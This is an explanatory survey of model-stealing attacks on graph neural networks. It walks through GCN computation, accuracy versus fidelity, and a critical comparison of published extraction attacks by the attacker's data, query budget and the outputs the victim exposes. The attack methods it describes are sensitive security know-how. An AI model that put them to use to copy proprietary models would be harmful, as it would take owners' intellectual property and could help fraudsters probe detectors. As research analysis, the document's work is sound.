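# Model-stealing attacks on graph neural networks compared by data access, query limits and exposed outputs

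## What does stealing a graph neural network involve?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that makes predictions about items in a network, such as people in a friendship network or papers that cite one another. It uses each item's own data and the data of the items connected to it. Model stealing, or model extraction, means copying such a model through its query interface, without obtaining its files. The attacker sends inputs to the original model (the victim), collects its answers and trains an imitation (the surrogate) on them.

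Companies run GNNs on very large networks. Weixin Pay, a Chinese payment service, uses one to detect credit fraud. The model was trained on 845 million behaviour records from about 498 million users, and Weixin Pay intervenes immediately when it scores a user as clearly high-risk (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2026, *Empowering Credit Risk Detection in Weixin Pay with Billion-Scale Deep Graph Learning*). The social network VK used a GNN to rank friend suggestions for 194 million users. In a live test, the GNN increased friend additions from recommendations by 16% compared with the existing system (Utushkin, Ovsiannikov and D'yakonov, 2026, *Scaling Graph Neural Networks for Friend Recommendation*).

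Owners treat such models as intellectual property because they have invested heavily in training data, tuning and optimisation (*Safety in Graph Machine Learning*, 2024). The Weixin Pay figures suggest that data is the larger part of that investment. Many competitors could afford a training run, which takes 16 hours on eight graphics processors, but very few could gather the records. *GraphIP-Bench* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs twelve stealing attacks under one protocol, identifies two further harms. A copy undercuts an owner who charges per query, and a copy of a fraud detector lets fraudsters test privately what gets past it.

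As these papers describe them, Weixin Pay and VK feed their scores and embeddings to other internal systems and don't sell queries to outsiders. Research on stealing mostly assumes instead that the owner hides the model and offers customers an interface that returns its outputs, an arrangement *CITED* (2026) calls graph machine learning as a service.

### How a GNN computes an answer

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that join them. Each node has features, a list of numbers that describe it. Cora, a small citation network used in much of this research, has 2,708 papers as nodes and 5,429 citation links as edges. Each paper has 1,433 features that represent its words. The usual task is node classification, which for Cora means assigning each paper to one of seven classes.

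Two matrices describe the graph. The feature matrix X has one row per node. The adjacency matrix A has one row and one column per node, with a 1 where an edge joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere.

A GNN combines the two by message passing. Each layer mixes every node's vector of numbers with the vectors of its neighbours. The textbook chapter *The Graph Neural Network Model* explains that after one layer, a node's vector carries information from its immediate neighbours, and after two, from their neighbours as well. A node's embedding is its vector just before classification.

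The best-known design is the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling (2016) introduced in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. With two layers it computes

f(A, X) = softmax( Â · ReLU( Â · X · W0 ) · W1 )

The innermost part of the formula, X · W0, multiplies each node's features by a matrix of learned weights. Multiplying by Â then mixes each node's result with those of its neighbours, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second layer repeats the mixing with another weight matrix, W1. Softmax then turns each node's final scores into class probabilities that add up to 1.

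The matrix Â is the adjacency matrix after two adjustments. Kipf and Welling first connect every node to itself, so that each node's sum includes its own features. They then divide the entry for nodes i and j by √(dᵢ · dⱼ), where dᵢ is the number of connections node i has, including the one to itself. Without scaling of this kind, nodes with many neighbours would produce far larger sums than other nodes.

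### A three-node example

In a small example, paper A is linked to paper B, and B is linked to paper C. Each paper has two features, which count the words "protein" and "market", and belongs to one of two classes, biology or economics. Paper A has features (3, 0), B has (0, 2) and C has (0, 4). To keep the arithmetic short, W0 and W1 are identity matrices, which leave the numbers unchanged. ReLU has no effect because no value is negative.

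A has two connections, B three and C two, counting self-connections. The entries of Â are therefore 1/2 for A with itself, 1/3 for B with itself, 1/√6 ≈ 0.408 for A with B and for B with C, and zero for A with C.

The first layer gives

- A: ½ · (3, 0) + 0.408 · (0, 2) = (1.50, 0.82)
- B: 0.408 · (3, 0) + ⅓ · (0, 2) + 0.408 · (0, 4) = (1.22, 2.30)

and the second layer gives, for A,

- ½ · (1.50, 0.82) + 0.408 · (1.22, 2.30) = (1.25, 1.35)

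Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 0.48 for biology and 0.52 for economics. The model therefore classifies A as economics, although A's only counted word is "protein".

| Graph in the query | A's scores (biology, economics) | Class probabilities | Answer for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.25, 1.35 | 0.48, 0.52 | Economics |
| C's features become (4, 0) | 1.92, 0.68 | 0.77, 0.23 | Biology |
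| The edge between B and C disappears | 1.50, 1.00 | 0.62, 0.38 | Biology |

A has the same features and the same single link in all three rows, but the answer for A changes because of a paper it has no link to.

This makes graphs awkward for an attacker. Someone copying an image classifier can train on pairs of picture and answer, because each picture is the complete input. Here the pair "features (3, 0), answer economics" omits the part of the input that determined the answer, so the same features can also come with the answer "biology".

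In *Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2022) measured how much ignoring edges weakens an attack. On Cora, a plain neural network that used only node features gave the same class as the victim for 59.0% of test papers, while a surrogate GNN, for which the attacker had guessed the missing edges from the features, reached 82.5%. The gap was smaller on Pubmed, a citation network of 19,717 papers, where the figures were 76.1% and 85.7%.

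### The attack, step by step

Zhao and colleagues find that every attack reported so far follows the same pattern. The attacker first assembles a query graph, the nodes, features and edges to submit. These may come from the victim's own network or a similar one, or the attacker may invent them. The attacker often guesses any missing parts. In one of Wu and colleagues' attacks, for instance, the attacker knows that certain neighbours exist but not their features, and estimates those features from known nodes nearby.

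The attacker then submits the query graph and records the answers. A two-layer GCN uses everything within two steps of a node, so a query about one node must include that neighbourhood. The query budget usually counts only the nodes for which the attacker obtains an answer, not the neighbours included as context.

Last comes training. Write Q for the set of queried nodes, r(v) for the victim's answer on node v, and f′ for the surrogate. The attacker adjusts the surrogate's weights to minimise

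Σ over v in Q of loss( f′(v), r(v) )

where the loss measures how far the surrogate's output lies from the recorded answer. Nodes without an answer can stay in the training graph. They add nothing to the sum directly, but their features still reach the queried nodes through message passing.

The surrogate need not share the victim's design, and it will almost never share its weights. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) point out in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* that no attacker could recover the exact weights of a ReLU network from its outputs, because doubling the weights into a neuron and halving the weights out of it leaves every output unchanged. The same holds for the GCN formula above, so researchers judge a stolen model by its behaviour.

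### Accuracy and fidelity

Two measures of behaviour are in common use:

- **Accuracy** is the share of test nodes that the surrogate classifies correctly.
- **Fidelity** is the share of test nodes on which surrogate and victim give the same class, right or wrong.

The two measures would be equal if the victim model made no mistakes, but real victim models do, and the measures can then differ widely. Suppose there are ten test nodes and two classes, and the victim misclassifies nodes 9 and 10.

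| Model | Wrong on nodes | Accuracy | Fidelity to the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 9, 10 | 80% | – |
| Surrogate P | 9, 10 | 80% | 100% |
| Surrogate Q | 1, 2 | 80% | 60% |
| Surrogate R | none | 100% | 80% |

P and Q are equally accurate, but P agrees with the victim on all ten nodes, while Q disagrees with it on four. R is the most accurate of the three but copies the victim less closely than P does.

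An attacker's choice of surrogate depends on the purpose, and Jagielski and colleagues distinguish two. In theft, the attacker wants a model that does the victim's job, to use or sell without paying for its development. Accuracy matters most, so the attacker would prefer R. In reconnaissance, the attacker wants to study the victim in order to attack it later, for example by searching for inputs that it misclassifies. This requires fidelity, which includes copying the victim's errors, so P would be most useful. Shen, He and colleagues (2021) applied both goals to GNNs in *Model Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks*. They note that a faithful copy also lets the attacker prepare such inputs offline, where the owner cannot detect the attempts.

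In one of Wu and colleagues' experiments on Cora, the surrogate was nearly as accurate as the victim (80.9% against 81.6%), but its fidelity was only 79.0%, so the two models disagreed on about one paper in five. Shen and colleagues observe that the attacker built this surrogate without querying the victim. The attacker trained it on other data from the same field instead.

High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that an attack extracted anything from the victim. Fidelity is better evidence, but it is well above zero for any two good models, because they agree wherever both are right. Two models with accuracies of 81.6% and 80.9% on the same test nodes must agree on at least 62.5% of them, even if the models are unrelated.

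### Transductive and inductive victims

What an attacker needs also depends on how the owner trains and offers the victim model. In the transductive setting, the owner trains the model on one fixed graph, and it makes predictions only for nodes in that graph. In the inductive setting, the model also classifies nodes and whole graphs that were not in the training data.

Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec argued in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* (2017) that production systems need inductive models because new users, posts and videos constantly arrive. Until then, the GCN had been applied only to fixed graphs. Their model, GraphSAGE, learns a general rule for combining a node's features with those of a sample of its neighbours.

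Whether a GCN can work inductively depends more on the set-up than on the formula. The sizes of W0 and W1 depend on the number of features and classes, not on the number of nodes, so the same weights can run on a different graph. *Machine Learning on Graphs* (2020) confirms that GCNs can work inductively but cautions that their weights may depend heavily on the graph used in training. The limit is stricter when nodes have no features and the designer gives each one a unique identifier instead, because W0 then has one row for each existing node and none for a new one.

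An attacker targeting a transductive victim needs access to some nodes in the victim's graph. Wu and colleagues imagine someone who opens several accounts in a financial credit network and so knows their profiles and transactions. The attacker may not be able to obtain the features of neighbouring accounts, which belong to other people.

Shen and colleagues call this setting unrealistic because the attacker's query graph is part of the graph the owner used to train the victim model. This objection is strong for a hosted service where customers submit their own graphs. It seems weaker for a social or payment network, where anyone who opens an account becomes a node. VK, for example, periodically retrains its model from scratch, so a new account that stayed active would presumably enter the training graph eventually.

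An attacker can query an inductive victim with their own graph, and none of its nodes need to appear in the victim's training data. A separate graph from the same domain is called a shadow graph, and it has to resemble the victim's data. In Shen and colleagues' main experiments, the two matched about as closely as possible because they came from the same dataset. Each dataset was split at random, with 20% of the nodes for training the victim, 30% for the attacker's query graph and 50% for testing. The attacker therefore had one and a half times as many nodes as the owner had trained on. Few real attackers would have so much closely matching data, although the study also tried smaller query graphs.

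### What attacks take for granted

Published attacks differ in what they assume about data, queries and outputs. The attacker may hold real node features, real edges, both or neither. Attacks also differ in how many answers the attacker can collect and whether the service enforces a query cap. Each answer may contain an embedding, a set of class probabilities or only the predicted class.

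## Which attacks exist, and what does each one assume?

Researchers have published attacks on GNNs since 2019, and each new paper usually changes several assumptions at once.

### The first attack: rewriting part of a live network

DeFazio and Ramesh described the first attack in *Adversarial Model Extraction on Graph Neural Networks* (2019). They assumed a victim model that classifies the members of a social network and accepts no separate query graphs. The attacker can only change the social network and observe how the model's outputs change.

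The attacker controls one node and everything within two steps of it. They know the features and edges in this neighbourhood, can alter both, and can read the victim's answer for each node. They see nothing of the rest of the network. The attack then runs as follows:

1. The attacker records the victim's answers for the neighbourhood as it stands.
2. They pick a class and give every node in the neighbourhood new features typical of that class. On Cora, this means drawing words at random according to how often they occur in the class.
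3. They link every node in the neighbourhood to every other.
4. They record the victim's answers for this altered version.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 for every class, often several times each, and train a two-layer GCN on all the versions as separate graphs.

The attacker rewrites the whole neighbourhood because of homophily, the tendency of connected nodes to share a class. A few unusual nodes among many similar ones would hardly change the victim model's outputs, so the attacker would learn little from them.

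The extra links reduce the influence of nodes the attacker cannot see. These nodes are three and four steps from the centre, and they also pass information to the outermost nodes in the neighbourhood. In a neighbourhood of 46 nodes, linking all of them gives each node 45 neighbours that the attacker controls, and these usually outweigh its links to the outside.

DeFazio and Ramesh also add stand-ins for the invisible nodes to the surrogate's training data. If the victim gives a node a higher probability for a class than it gives the centre, the attacker attaches invented neighbours for that class to the node. The number of invented neighbours is twice the difference in probability multiplied by the node's number of links, so a node with ten links and a probability 0.2 higher than the centre's gets four. The invented nodes exist only in the attacker's copy, so they require no queries and cannot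 arouse suspicion.

For ten randomly chosen starting nodes on Cora, with ten altered versions per class, the surrogate's fidelity averaged 77%. The neighbourhoods contained 46 nodes on average, or 1.7% of the graph. Further tests varied the number of versions:

| Dataset | Nodes controlled | Fidelity, one version per class | Fidelity, about 70 versions in total | Fidelity, about 700 versions in total |
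|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 13 | 36% | 81% | 82% |
| Cora | 48 | 67% | 81% | 83% |
| Pubmed | 16 | 67% | 80% | 83% |
| Pubmed | 75 | 72% | 81% | 82% |

An attacker with a small neighbourhood can thus compensate by using more versions of it, but gains little beyond about 70. Seventy versions of a neighbourhood of only 46 nodes yield about 3,200 answers, more than the number of papers in Cora.

The attacker also has to know how often each word occurs in each class, and DeFazio and Ramesh calculated these frequencies from the datasets themselves. This assumption is generous because naive Bayes, a simple method for classifying texts, uses the same frequencies and could sort Cora's papers without querying the victim. DeFazio and Ramesh did not compare their attack with a baseline because they found no earlier method that suited the problem, so it is unclear how much of the 80% fidelity came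 from the victim's responses.

DeFazio and Ramesh acknowledged that turning a sparse neighbourhood into a fully linked one, up to 700 times, would be highly suspicious. Controlling everything within two steps could also take about 10,000 cooperating users, because people on social networks often have hundreds of friends. An attacker could instead add isolated nodes and query each one separately, but DeFazio and Ramesh thought the large number needed would look suspicious too. They suggested a separate group of fake accounts for future work.

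### The attacks that followed

Wu and colleagues defined seven attacks that no longer require the attacker to alter the network. The attacks are numbered 0 to 6 and differ in whether the attacker has node features, edges or a shadow graph. Attack-0 uses the features and edges of the queried nodes, Attack-1 only their features, and Attack-2 only the edges of the victim's graph. Attack-3 uses only a shadow graph and sends no queries. Attacks 4, 5 and 6 add a shadow graph to Attacks 0, 1 and 2, respectively.

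Shen and colleagues moved to inductive victims and varied the output, which is an embedding, a set of class probabilities or a t-SNE projection for each node. A t-SNE projection gives each node two plotting coordinates, computed from the embeddings of a whole batch. Services might offer it for drawing graphs. For each of the three outputs, the attacker either has the edges of the query graph or has to guess them, which makes six attacks. *Efficient Model-Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (2024) added an attack that also targets inductive victims and learns from embeddings.

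Zhuang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Secrets without Data*, introduced StealGNN, an attack that uses no real data. A second neural network generates the features and edges of the query graphs, and the victim model returns only the predicted class. They also attacked link-prediction models, which estimate whether an edge joins two nodes.

Two papers focus on the number of queries. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CEGA*, let the attacker query a few nodes at a time and use the answers so far to choose the next ones. They suggest that the edge information used in a 2024 attack by Guan and colleagues could help in the early rounds. Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models*, have the attacker prepare most of the surrogate before the first query. The attacker then uses the few permitted queries only to train the surrogate's last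 part, which turns embeddings into classes.

Some services also explain their predictions, and an attacker can use the explanations as extra training data. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Defensive Mechanisms Against Model Extraction Attacks*, Muñoz and Dong reproduced an attack that also trains the surrogate to match the victim's explanations. They tested it on graph classification, where the model assigns one class to a whole graph.

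### A published comparison, checked

Podhajski and colleagues sorted five of these attacks by data access, access to the victim, and output:

| Attack | Setting | Data access | Victim access | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuang and colleagues | Both | None | Unlimited | Predictions |
| Wu and colleagues | Transductive | Limited | Unlimited | Predictions |
| *Efficient Model-Stealing Attacks* | Inductive | Limited | Unlimited | Embeddings and predictions |
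| Shen and colleagues | Inductive | Limited | Unlimited | Embeddings and predictions |
| Podhajski and colleagues | Both | Limited | Limited | Predictions |

The settings agree with the original papers, but several other entries need explanation.

"Unlimited" means only that the researchers set no cap, and every experiment used a finite number of queries. In Attacks 0 to 2, Wu and colleagues queried about 25% of the nodes, or roughly 680 on Cora and 4,900 on Pubmed. In their main experiments, Shen and colleagues queried between about 900 and 10,300 nodes, depending on the dataset. Zhuang and colleagues set a limit of 100 queries, but each query was a graph of 250 nodes, so the attacker received 25,000 answers. The true number may be higher, because one version of StealGNN also sends the victim slightly altered copies of each graph to work out how to improve the next one, and the figure of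 100 may not include these.

Wang and colleagues studied tight query limits before Podhajski and colleagues, who suggest they were the first to do so. Wang and colleagues let the attacker query only two to twenty nodes per class. On Coauthor Physics, a network of 34,493 researchers in five classes, that is 10 to 100 nodes.

The term "limited data access" covers very different attackers. In Wu and colleagues' Attack-2, the attacker has no features. Podhajski and colleagues' attacker has features and edges for many more nodes than the query cap allows, and this surplus is central to the method. In the transductive experiments, the attacker apparently has the whole graph, including the test nodes, and lacks only the labels.

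The victim model in Shen and colleagues' attacks returns a prediction, an embedding or a t-SNE projection, but only one of these at a time. The table's entry, "Embeddings and predictions", is therefore misleading, and it omits the projection. When the victim returns an embedding or a projection, it doesn't output a class, so the surrogate learns which class each embedding belongs to from true labels that the attacker already has.

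For Wu and colleagues, the table lists only predicted classes, but two of the original papers conflict on this. Shen and colleagues write that both earlier attacks, by DeFazio and Ramesh and by Wu and colleagues, rely on class probabilities. Wu and colleagues, however, list output probabilities among the things their attacker does not know. Attack-6 is the clearest evidence for the table's entry. One of its parts has to learn from class probabilities, and Wu and colleagues train that part on probabilities from their own models of the shadow graph because, they explain, the attacker cannot get any from the victim.

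The table entry is correct. LabRAI's later reimplementation of the attacks, the *pygip.models.attack.mea* package, also supports it, because its version of Attack-1 reads "query labels" from a file.

Shen and colleagues' description partly fits DeFazio and Ramesh's attack. Their introduction mentions only predicted labels, but their training method assumes that the victim returns class probabilities. In preliminary tests, though, fidelity was higher when they kept only the most likely class.

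### True labels

An attacker with true labels knows the correct class of some nodes before querying the victim model, and so can train a model without any queries. That model is a zero-query baseline, and only what the attack achieves beyond it counts as stolen.

Shen and colleagues assume that the attacker has the true label of every query node. Since the query graph is larger than the victim's training set, their attacker has more labelled nodes than the model's owner. If the edges are missing, the attacker needs the labels before the first query, because the method for guessing edges searches for a graph on which classification works well. According to Podhajski and colleagues, the attack in *Efficient Model-Stealing Attacks* also trains the last part of the surrogate on available class labels.

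To show that querying the victim helps, Shen and colleagues compared their results on Pubmed with those of Wu and colleagues' Attack-3, which sends no queries. Shen and colleagues' surrogates reached a fidelity of 90% to 92% when the victim returned class probabilities, against 82% for Attack-3. However, Wu and colleagues' victim was 80.6% accurate, while Shen and colleagues' victims were at least 90.5% accurate. More accurate models agree with each other more often, so part of the gap may come from the victims' accuracy rather than from querying. A fairer baseline would be a model trained on Shen and colleagues' own labelled nodes without using the victim.

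Wu and colleagues' Attacks 0 to 2 need no true labels, but their Attacks 3 to 6 use the shadow graph's true labels. DeFazio and Ramesh's attacker has word frequencies for each class, which someone must have calculated from labelled papers. StealGNN, CEGA and the attack by Podhajski and colleagues train the surrogate only on the victim model's outputs.

### Overlap with the training graph

In the transductive attacks by Wu, Wang, Podhajski and their colleagues, the queried nodes belong to the victim's training graph. Most of these nodes had no label during training, but their features still influenced the victim.

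Overlap between queried nodes and test nodes can also distort measured fidelity. Wu and colleagues chose the nodes for Attack-0 at random from the whole graph, and they don't mention excluding test nodes. If they didn't exclude them, the attacker would already have had the victim's answers for about 250 of the 1,000 test papers on Cora, and fidelity on those papers would partly reflect memorization. LabRAI's version of Attack-2 avoids this by testing only on nodes the attacker hasn't queried.

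Shen and colleagues' attacker needs only data similar to the victim's training data, so Zhuang and colleagues go too far when they write that earlier attacks fail without the training data itself.

### Data from the same distribution

Attacks that assume the attacker has data similar to the owner's may be tested on very similar data. Podhajski and colleagues, like Shen and colleagues, take the attacker's and the owner's graphs from the same dataset. Wu and colleagues' shadow graph is a harder test because they divided the network into communities, groups of nodes with many links among themselves, and gave some communities to the owner and the others to the attacker.

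Using the same dataset as the owner also tells the attacker what the features mean. On Cora, both sides describe a paper with the same words in the same order. An attacker who collected their own papers would first have to find out which words the owner used. For StealGNN, the attacker needs to know how many features the victim model takes, but not what they mean.

Podhajski and colleagues tested how much similarity matters by altering node features on Coauthor Physics. The surrogate's accuracy was 90.0% on the original data, 88.5% with half of the features altered and 82.8% with 70% altered, which suggests that the attack tolerates moderate differences. However, the accuracy and fidelity on the original data (90.0% and 84.1%) differ from those in the main experiment (91.2% and 92.7%). They are identical to the results of a separate experiment in which the victim model was set to return wrong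 answers 10% of the time. The test may therefore mix the effect of unfamiliar data with that of a noisy victim.

### The attacks side by side

The next table adds these assumptions to the comparison. "Answers collected" is the number of node outputs the victim returns, counting repeated queries about the same node separately.

| Attack | Setting | Features | Edges | True labels held | Same distribution as the victim's data | Answers collected | Output | Task |
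|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeFazio and Ramesh | Transductive | Two-step neighbourhood | Two-step neighbourhood | Word frequencies per class | Yes, victim's own graph | About 3,200 on Cora (70 versions) | Class probabilities | Node classification |
| Wu and colleagues, Attack-0 | Transductive | Queried nodes | Queried nodes and their surroundings | None | Yes, victim's own graph | About 25% of nodes | Class only | Node classification |
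| Attack-1 | Transductive | Queried nodes | None | None | Yes, victim's own graph | About 25% of nodes | Class only | Node classification |
| Attack-2 | Transductive | None | Whole graph | None | Yes, victim's own graph | About 25% of nodes | Class only | Node classification |
| Attack-3 | Transductive | Shadow graph | Shadow graph | Shadow graph | Same network, other communities | None | None | Node classification |
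| Attacks 4–6 | Transductive | As in 0–2, plus shadow graph | As in 0–2, plus shadow graph | Shadow graph | Victim's own graph and other communities | About 10% of nodes | Class only | Node classification |
| Shen and colleagues | Inductive | Query nodes | All or none | Query nodes | Yes, random part of the dataset | 30% of the dataset | Embedding, class probabilities or t-SNE projection | Node classification |
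| *Efficient Model-Stealing Attacks* | Inductive | Some | Some | Query nodes | Yes | No cap imposed | Embeddings | Node classification |
| Zhuang and colleagues | Both | None | None | None | No, invented graphs | 25,000 or more | Class only | Node classification, link prediction |
| Wang and colleagues | Transductive | All candidate nodes | Among candidate nodes | None | Yes, victim's own graph | 2 to 20 per class | Class probabilities | Node classification |
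| Podhajski and colleagues | Both | Attacker's whole graph | Attacker's whole graph | None | Yes, same dataset | 5 to 50 (transductive), 10 to 500 (inductive) | Class only | Node classification |

Wang and colleagues classify CEGA's set-up as Attack-0, but the table shows that CEGA gives the attacker more node features. An Attack-0 attacker has features only for the nodes they query, while a CEGA attacker has them for every candidate, including the many they never query. The CEGA attacker can use all of these features to choose queries and train the surrogate.

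Attacks from different papers usually differ in several assumptions at once, so a gap between their published scores can't be attributed to any one of them. Comparisons within one paper are safer because fewer assumptions change. Wu and colleagues' Attack-0 and Attack-1 differ only in whether the attacker has edges. Shen and colleagues' six attacks differ only in the attacker's access to edges and the type of output the model returns.

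## What does an attacker lose without node features or without edges?

Wu and colleagues provide the most direct measurement, because their Attacks 0, 1 and 2 target the same victims and all use predicted classes for about 25% of the nodes. Each victim is a two-layer GCN that its owner trained on a whole citation network. The networks are Cora, Pubmed and Citeseer, which has 3,327 papers in six classes.

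The victim model already has every node feature and edge in the graph, so its outputs don't depend on what the attacker knows. Missing data matters in the next step, when the attacker has to fill the gaps in the graph used to train the surrogate.

### Attack-0: all nearby edges, some features

In Attack-0, the attacker knows the features of the queried papers and all links within two steps of them. The features of the other papers in these neighbourhoods are missing. They influenced the victim's answers, so the attacker estimates them, relying on the tendency of linked papers to use similar words:

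x′ = α · Σ x/(n·D) + (1 − α) · Σ x/(m·D)

The first sum covers the n known papers one step away, and the second covers the m known papers two steps away. For each known paper, x is the value of the feature and D is the number of links. The factor α sets how much the direct neighbours count.

Suppose the attacker wants to find out whether a paper contains the word "protein" and sets α to 0.8. The attacker knows two direct neighbours, with 2 and 4 links, and one paper two steps away, with 2 links. All three contain the word (x = 1).

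- One step away: 1/(2·2) + 1/(2·4) = 0.375
- Two steps away: 1/(1·2) = 0.5
- Estimate: 0.8 · 0.375 + 0.2 · 0.5 = 0.4

All three known papers contain the word, but the estimate is well below 1 because the formula divides by the number of links. The pseudocode in the same paper divides by D twice, which would give 0.175. The second division is probably a mistake, since both the formula and the explanation divide once.

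The attacker can usually base an estimate on at least one known neighbour. Papers in Cora have four links on average, and if the attacker has queried a random quarter of the network, a paper with four links has a 68% chance of at least one known neighbour.

The estimates help only a little, however. Compared with using no invented neighbours, estimating features for direct neighbours raised fidelity from 86.9% to 89.6% on Cora, from 81.6% to 84.8% on Citeseer and from 87.9% to 89.0% on Pubmed. The gain on Pubmed is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was 3 points. Adding invented papers two steps away made the surrogate slightly worse than adding direct neighbours alone. Changing α mostly moved the results by less than five points.

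### Attack-1: features without edges

In Attack-1, the attacker has the features of the queried papers but none of their links. Wu and colleagues give the hypothetical example of someone who exploits a weakness in a credit system to obtain customers' profiles but not their transactions.

The attacker guesses the edges with a method called Learning Discrete Structures (LDS). LDS assigns a probability to each possible edge and adjusts these probabilities until a GNN classifies well on the resulting graph. This requires class labels, which presumably come from the victim model's outputs, since an Attack-1 attacker has no true labels. The attacker then trains the surrogate on the queried papers and the guessed edges.

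Wu and colleagues do not state which edges the surrogate uses when it classifies the test papers. If it uses the real edges, the attacker lacks them only during training, and the results overstate what an attacker with no edges at all could achieve.

### Attack-2: edges without features

In Attack-2, the attacker knows every link in the network but no features, not even those of the queried papers. This could happen on a social network where friendships are public and profiles are private.

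The attacker gives each paper a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 at the paper's position. In a network of three papers, A becomes (1, 0, 0), B becomes (0, 1, 0) and C becomes (0, 0, 1). The feature matrix X is then the identity matrix, so the product X · W0 in the GCN formula is W0. Each paper has its own row of weights, and the surrogate can learn only from the links.

Training on the victim's answer "economics" for A changes A's row and the rows of all papers within two steps, because message passing carries their rows to A. Papers near A then become more likely to receive the same class, so the surrogate in effect spreads the victim's answers along the links. It never learns that the word "protein" suggests biology. Like any GCN that uses identifiers in place of features, it also can't classify papers that join the network later.

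### What each gap costs

The table compares the three attacks with the plain neural network that Wu and colleagues trained on features alone.

| Model | Known to the attacker | Fidelity: Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed | Accuracy: Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | – | – | – | – | 81.6% | 71.3% | 80.0% |
| Attack-0 | Some features, nearby edges | 89.6% | 84.8% | 89.0% | 79.9% | 68.4% | 73.6% |
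| Attack-1 | Some features | 82.5% | 75.4% | 85.7% | 79.8% | 70.8% | 75.1% |
| Attack-2 | All edges | 80.9% | 60.2% | 72.8% | 76.2% | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Features-only network | Features | 59.0% | 63.2% | 76.1% | 57.7% | 59.6% | 72.7% |

Without the edges, fidelity falls by 7.1 points on Cora, 9.4 on Citeseer and 3.3 on Pubmed, while accuracy is almost the same on Cora and slightly higher on the other two. On these datasets, an attacker who wants a working classifier therefore loses nothing, but one who wants to study the victim's mistakes loses a good deal. This is probably because some of those mistakes come from particular links, so a surrogate trained on guessed links can classify just as well but make different mistakes.

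An attacker loses more without node features than without edges. Attack-2's fidelity is 8.7 points lower than Attack-0's on Cora, 24.6 points lower on Citeseer and 16.2 points lower on Pubmed, and its accuracy is lower on all three. On Citeseer and Pubmed, Attack-2 also does worse than the features-only network, even though the attacker has every edge in the graph. The gap between Attack-2 and the features-only network on Pubmed is about as large as the variation between runs.

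The main reason is that the attacker can guess edges from features but has no comparable way to guess features from edges. Two papers with similar words are plausibly linked, but a link doesn't reveal which of 1,433 words either paper contains. Wu and colleagues argue that inferring features from classes and links would mean reversing the victim model's calculation, which is harder than copying it. Attack-1 therefore uses a reasonable guess for the missing edges, while Attack-2 uses a placeholder for the missing features.

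The comparison therefore depends on how good the substitutes are as well as how much the original data matters. Wu and colleagues gave an edges-only attacker features from a shadow graph, and fidelity on Citeseer reached 73.1%, although the victim model was different.

The balance also varies between networks. Attack-2 nearly matches Attack-1 on Cora but fails on Citeseer, where papers average only 2.8 links and the answers can't spread far. Pubmed papers average 4.5 links, but their words are so informative that even the features-only network does fairly well. All three are citation networks, and features may matter less in networks where they describe nodes poorly. In their 2026 benchmark, Zhao and colleagues found that strong attacks lost almost nothing when either features or edges were missing.

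### Rebuilding edges for an inductive victim

If the victim is inductive, an attacker without edges needs to obtain some before sending the first query, because the victim does not hold the attacker's graph and the attacker has to submit one. Shen and colleagues suggest that an attacker might lack edges after collecting user profiles from a service that hides its users' connections, or as an employee with access to a company's user data but not its relationship data.

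Their attacker rebuilds the edges without contacting the victim, using a method called IDGL:

1. The attacker links each query node to the 24 nodes with the most similar features. This is the nearest-neighbour graph, and it serves only as a starting point.
2. A GraphSAGE model learns to predict the query nodes' true classes on this graph.
3. IDGL compares the embeddings that the model computes and revises the edges, so that nodes with similar embeddings become linked.
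4. IDGL keeps adjusting the model and the edges together. It minimises the classification error plus penalties that control how smooth, connected and sparse the graph is.
5. The attacker keeps only the edges that score above 0.99.

The final graph need not contain any of the original nearest-neighbour edges.

IDGL learns edges that make classification easier, which often join nodes of the same class because of homophily. The finished graph contains information about the classes as well as the features, so an attacker with features alone could not build it.

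Shen and colleagues tested the method on a larger version of Citeseer, with 4,230 papers. The victim model, which returned embeddings, was a graph attention network (GAT), a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

| Edges in the query graph | Surrogate's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Real edges | 87.7% |
| Rebuilt with IDGL | 87.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 73.7% |
| Random | 41.1% |

IDGL thus did as well as the real edges, but the two simpler methods were at a disadvantage because both gave each paper 24 links on average, while papers in the real network have about 2.5. With 24 random neighbours, a paper's own words count for very little next to those of unrelated papers. A nearest-neighbour graph with two or three links per paper would have been a fairer comparison. The test also didn't include an attack that submits the papers without edges, so it doesn't show how much of the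 87.9% the attacker could have achieved from features alone.

### Why guessed edges sometimes beat real ones

In many of Shen and colleagues' experiments, the attacker did better without the real edges than with them. In one Citeseer experiment, the victim was a graph isomorphism network (GIN) that returned class probabilities. A GraphSAGE surrogate reached a fidelity of 80.6% with the real edges and 86.2% with rebuilt ones.

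Shen and colleagues explain this with an argument from the IDGL paper. Real graphs can contain errors or lack important links, and they were not designed for classification. IDGL chooses edges to make classification easier, so its graph can be more useful than the real one.

This is plausible, but whether the victim is transductive or inductive probably matters too. In the three-paper example from the first section, the victim classified A as economics because C influenced it through B. Without the link between B and C, the victim classified A as biology. Suppose the attacker doesn't know about that link.

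- **Transductive victim:** It uses the real graph and answers "economics". The attacker then trains the surrogate on a graph without the link, where the victim's own formula would give "biology". The surrogate learns from a wrong example.
- **Inductive victim:** It uses the graph that the attacker submits and answers "biology". This is a correct example of how the victim behaves, even though the graph is wrong.

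Guessed edges do less damage when the victim is inductive, because the attacker knows the complete input that produced each answer. This may be why missing edges reduced fidelity in all three of Wu and colleagues' comparisons but often not in Shen and colleagues'. The guessed edges still have to be realistic enough for the surrogate to learn something that applies to real graphs, and random edges evidently were not.

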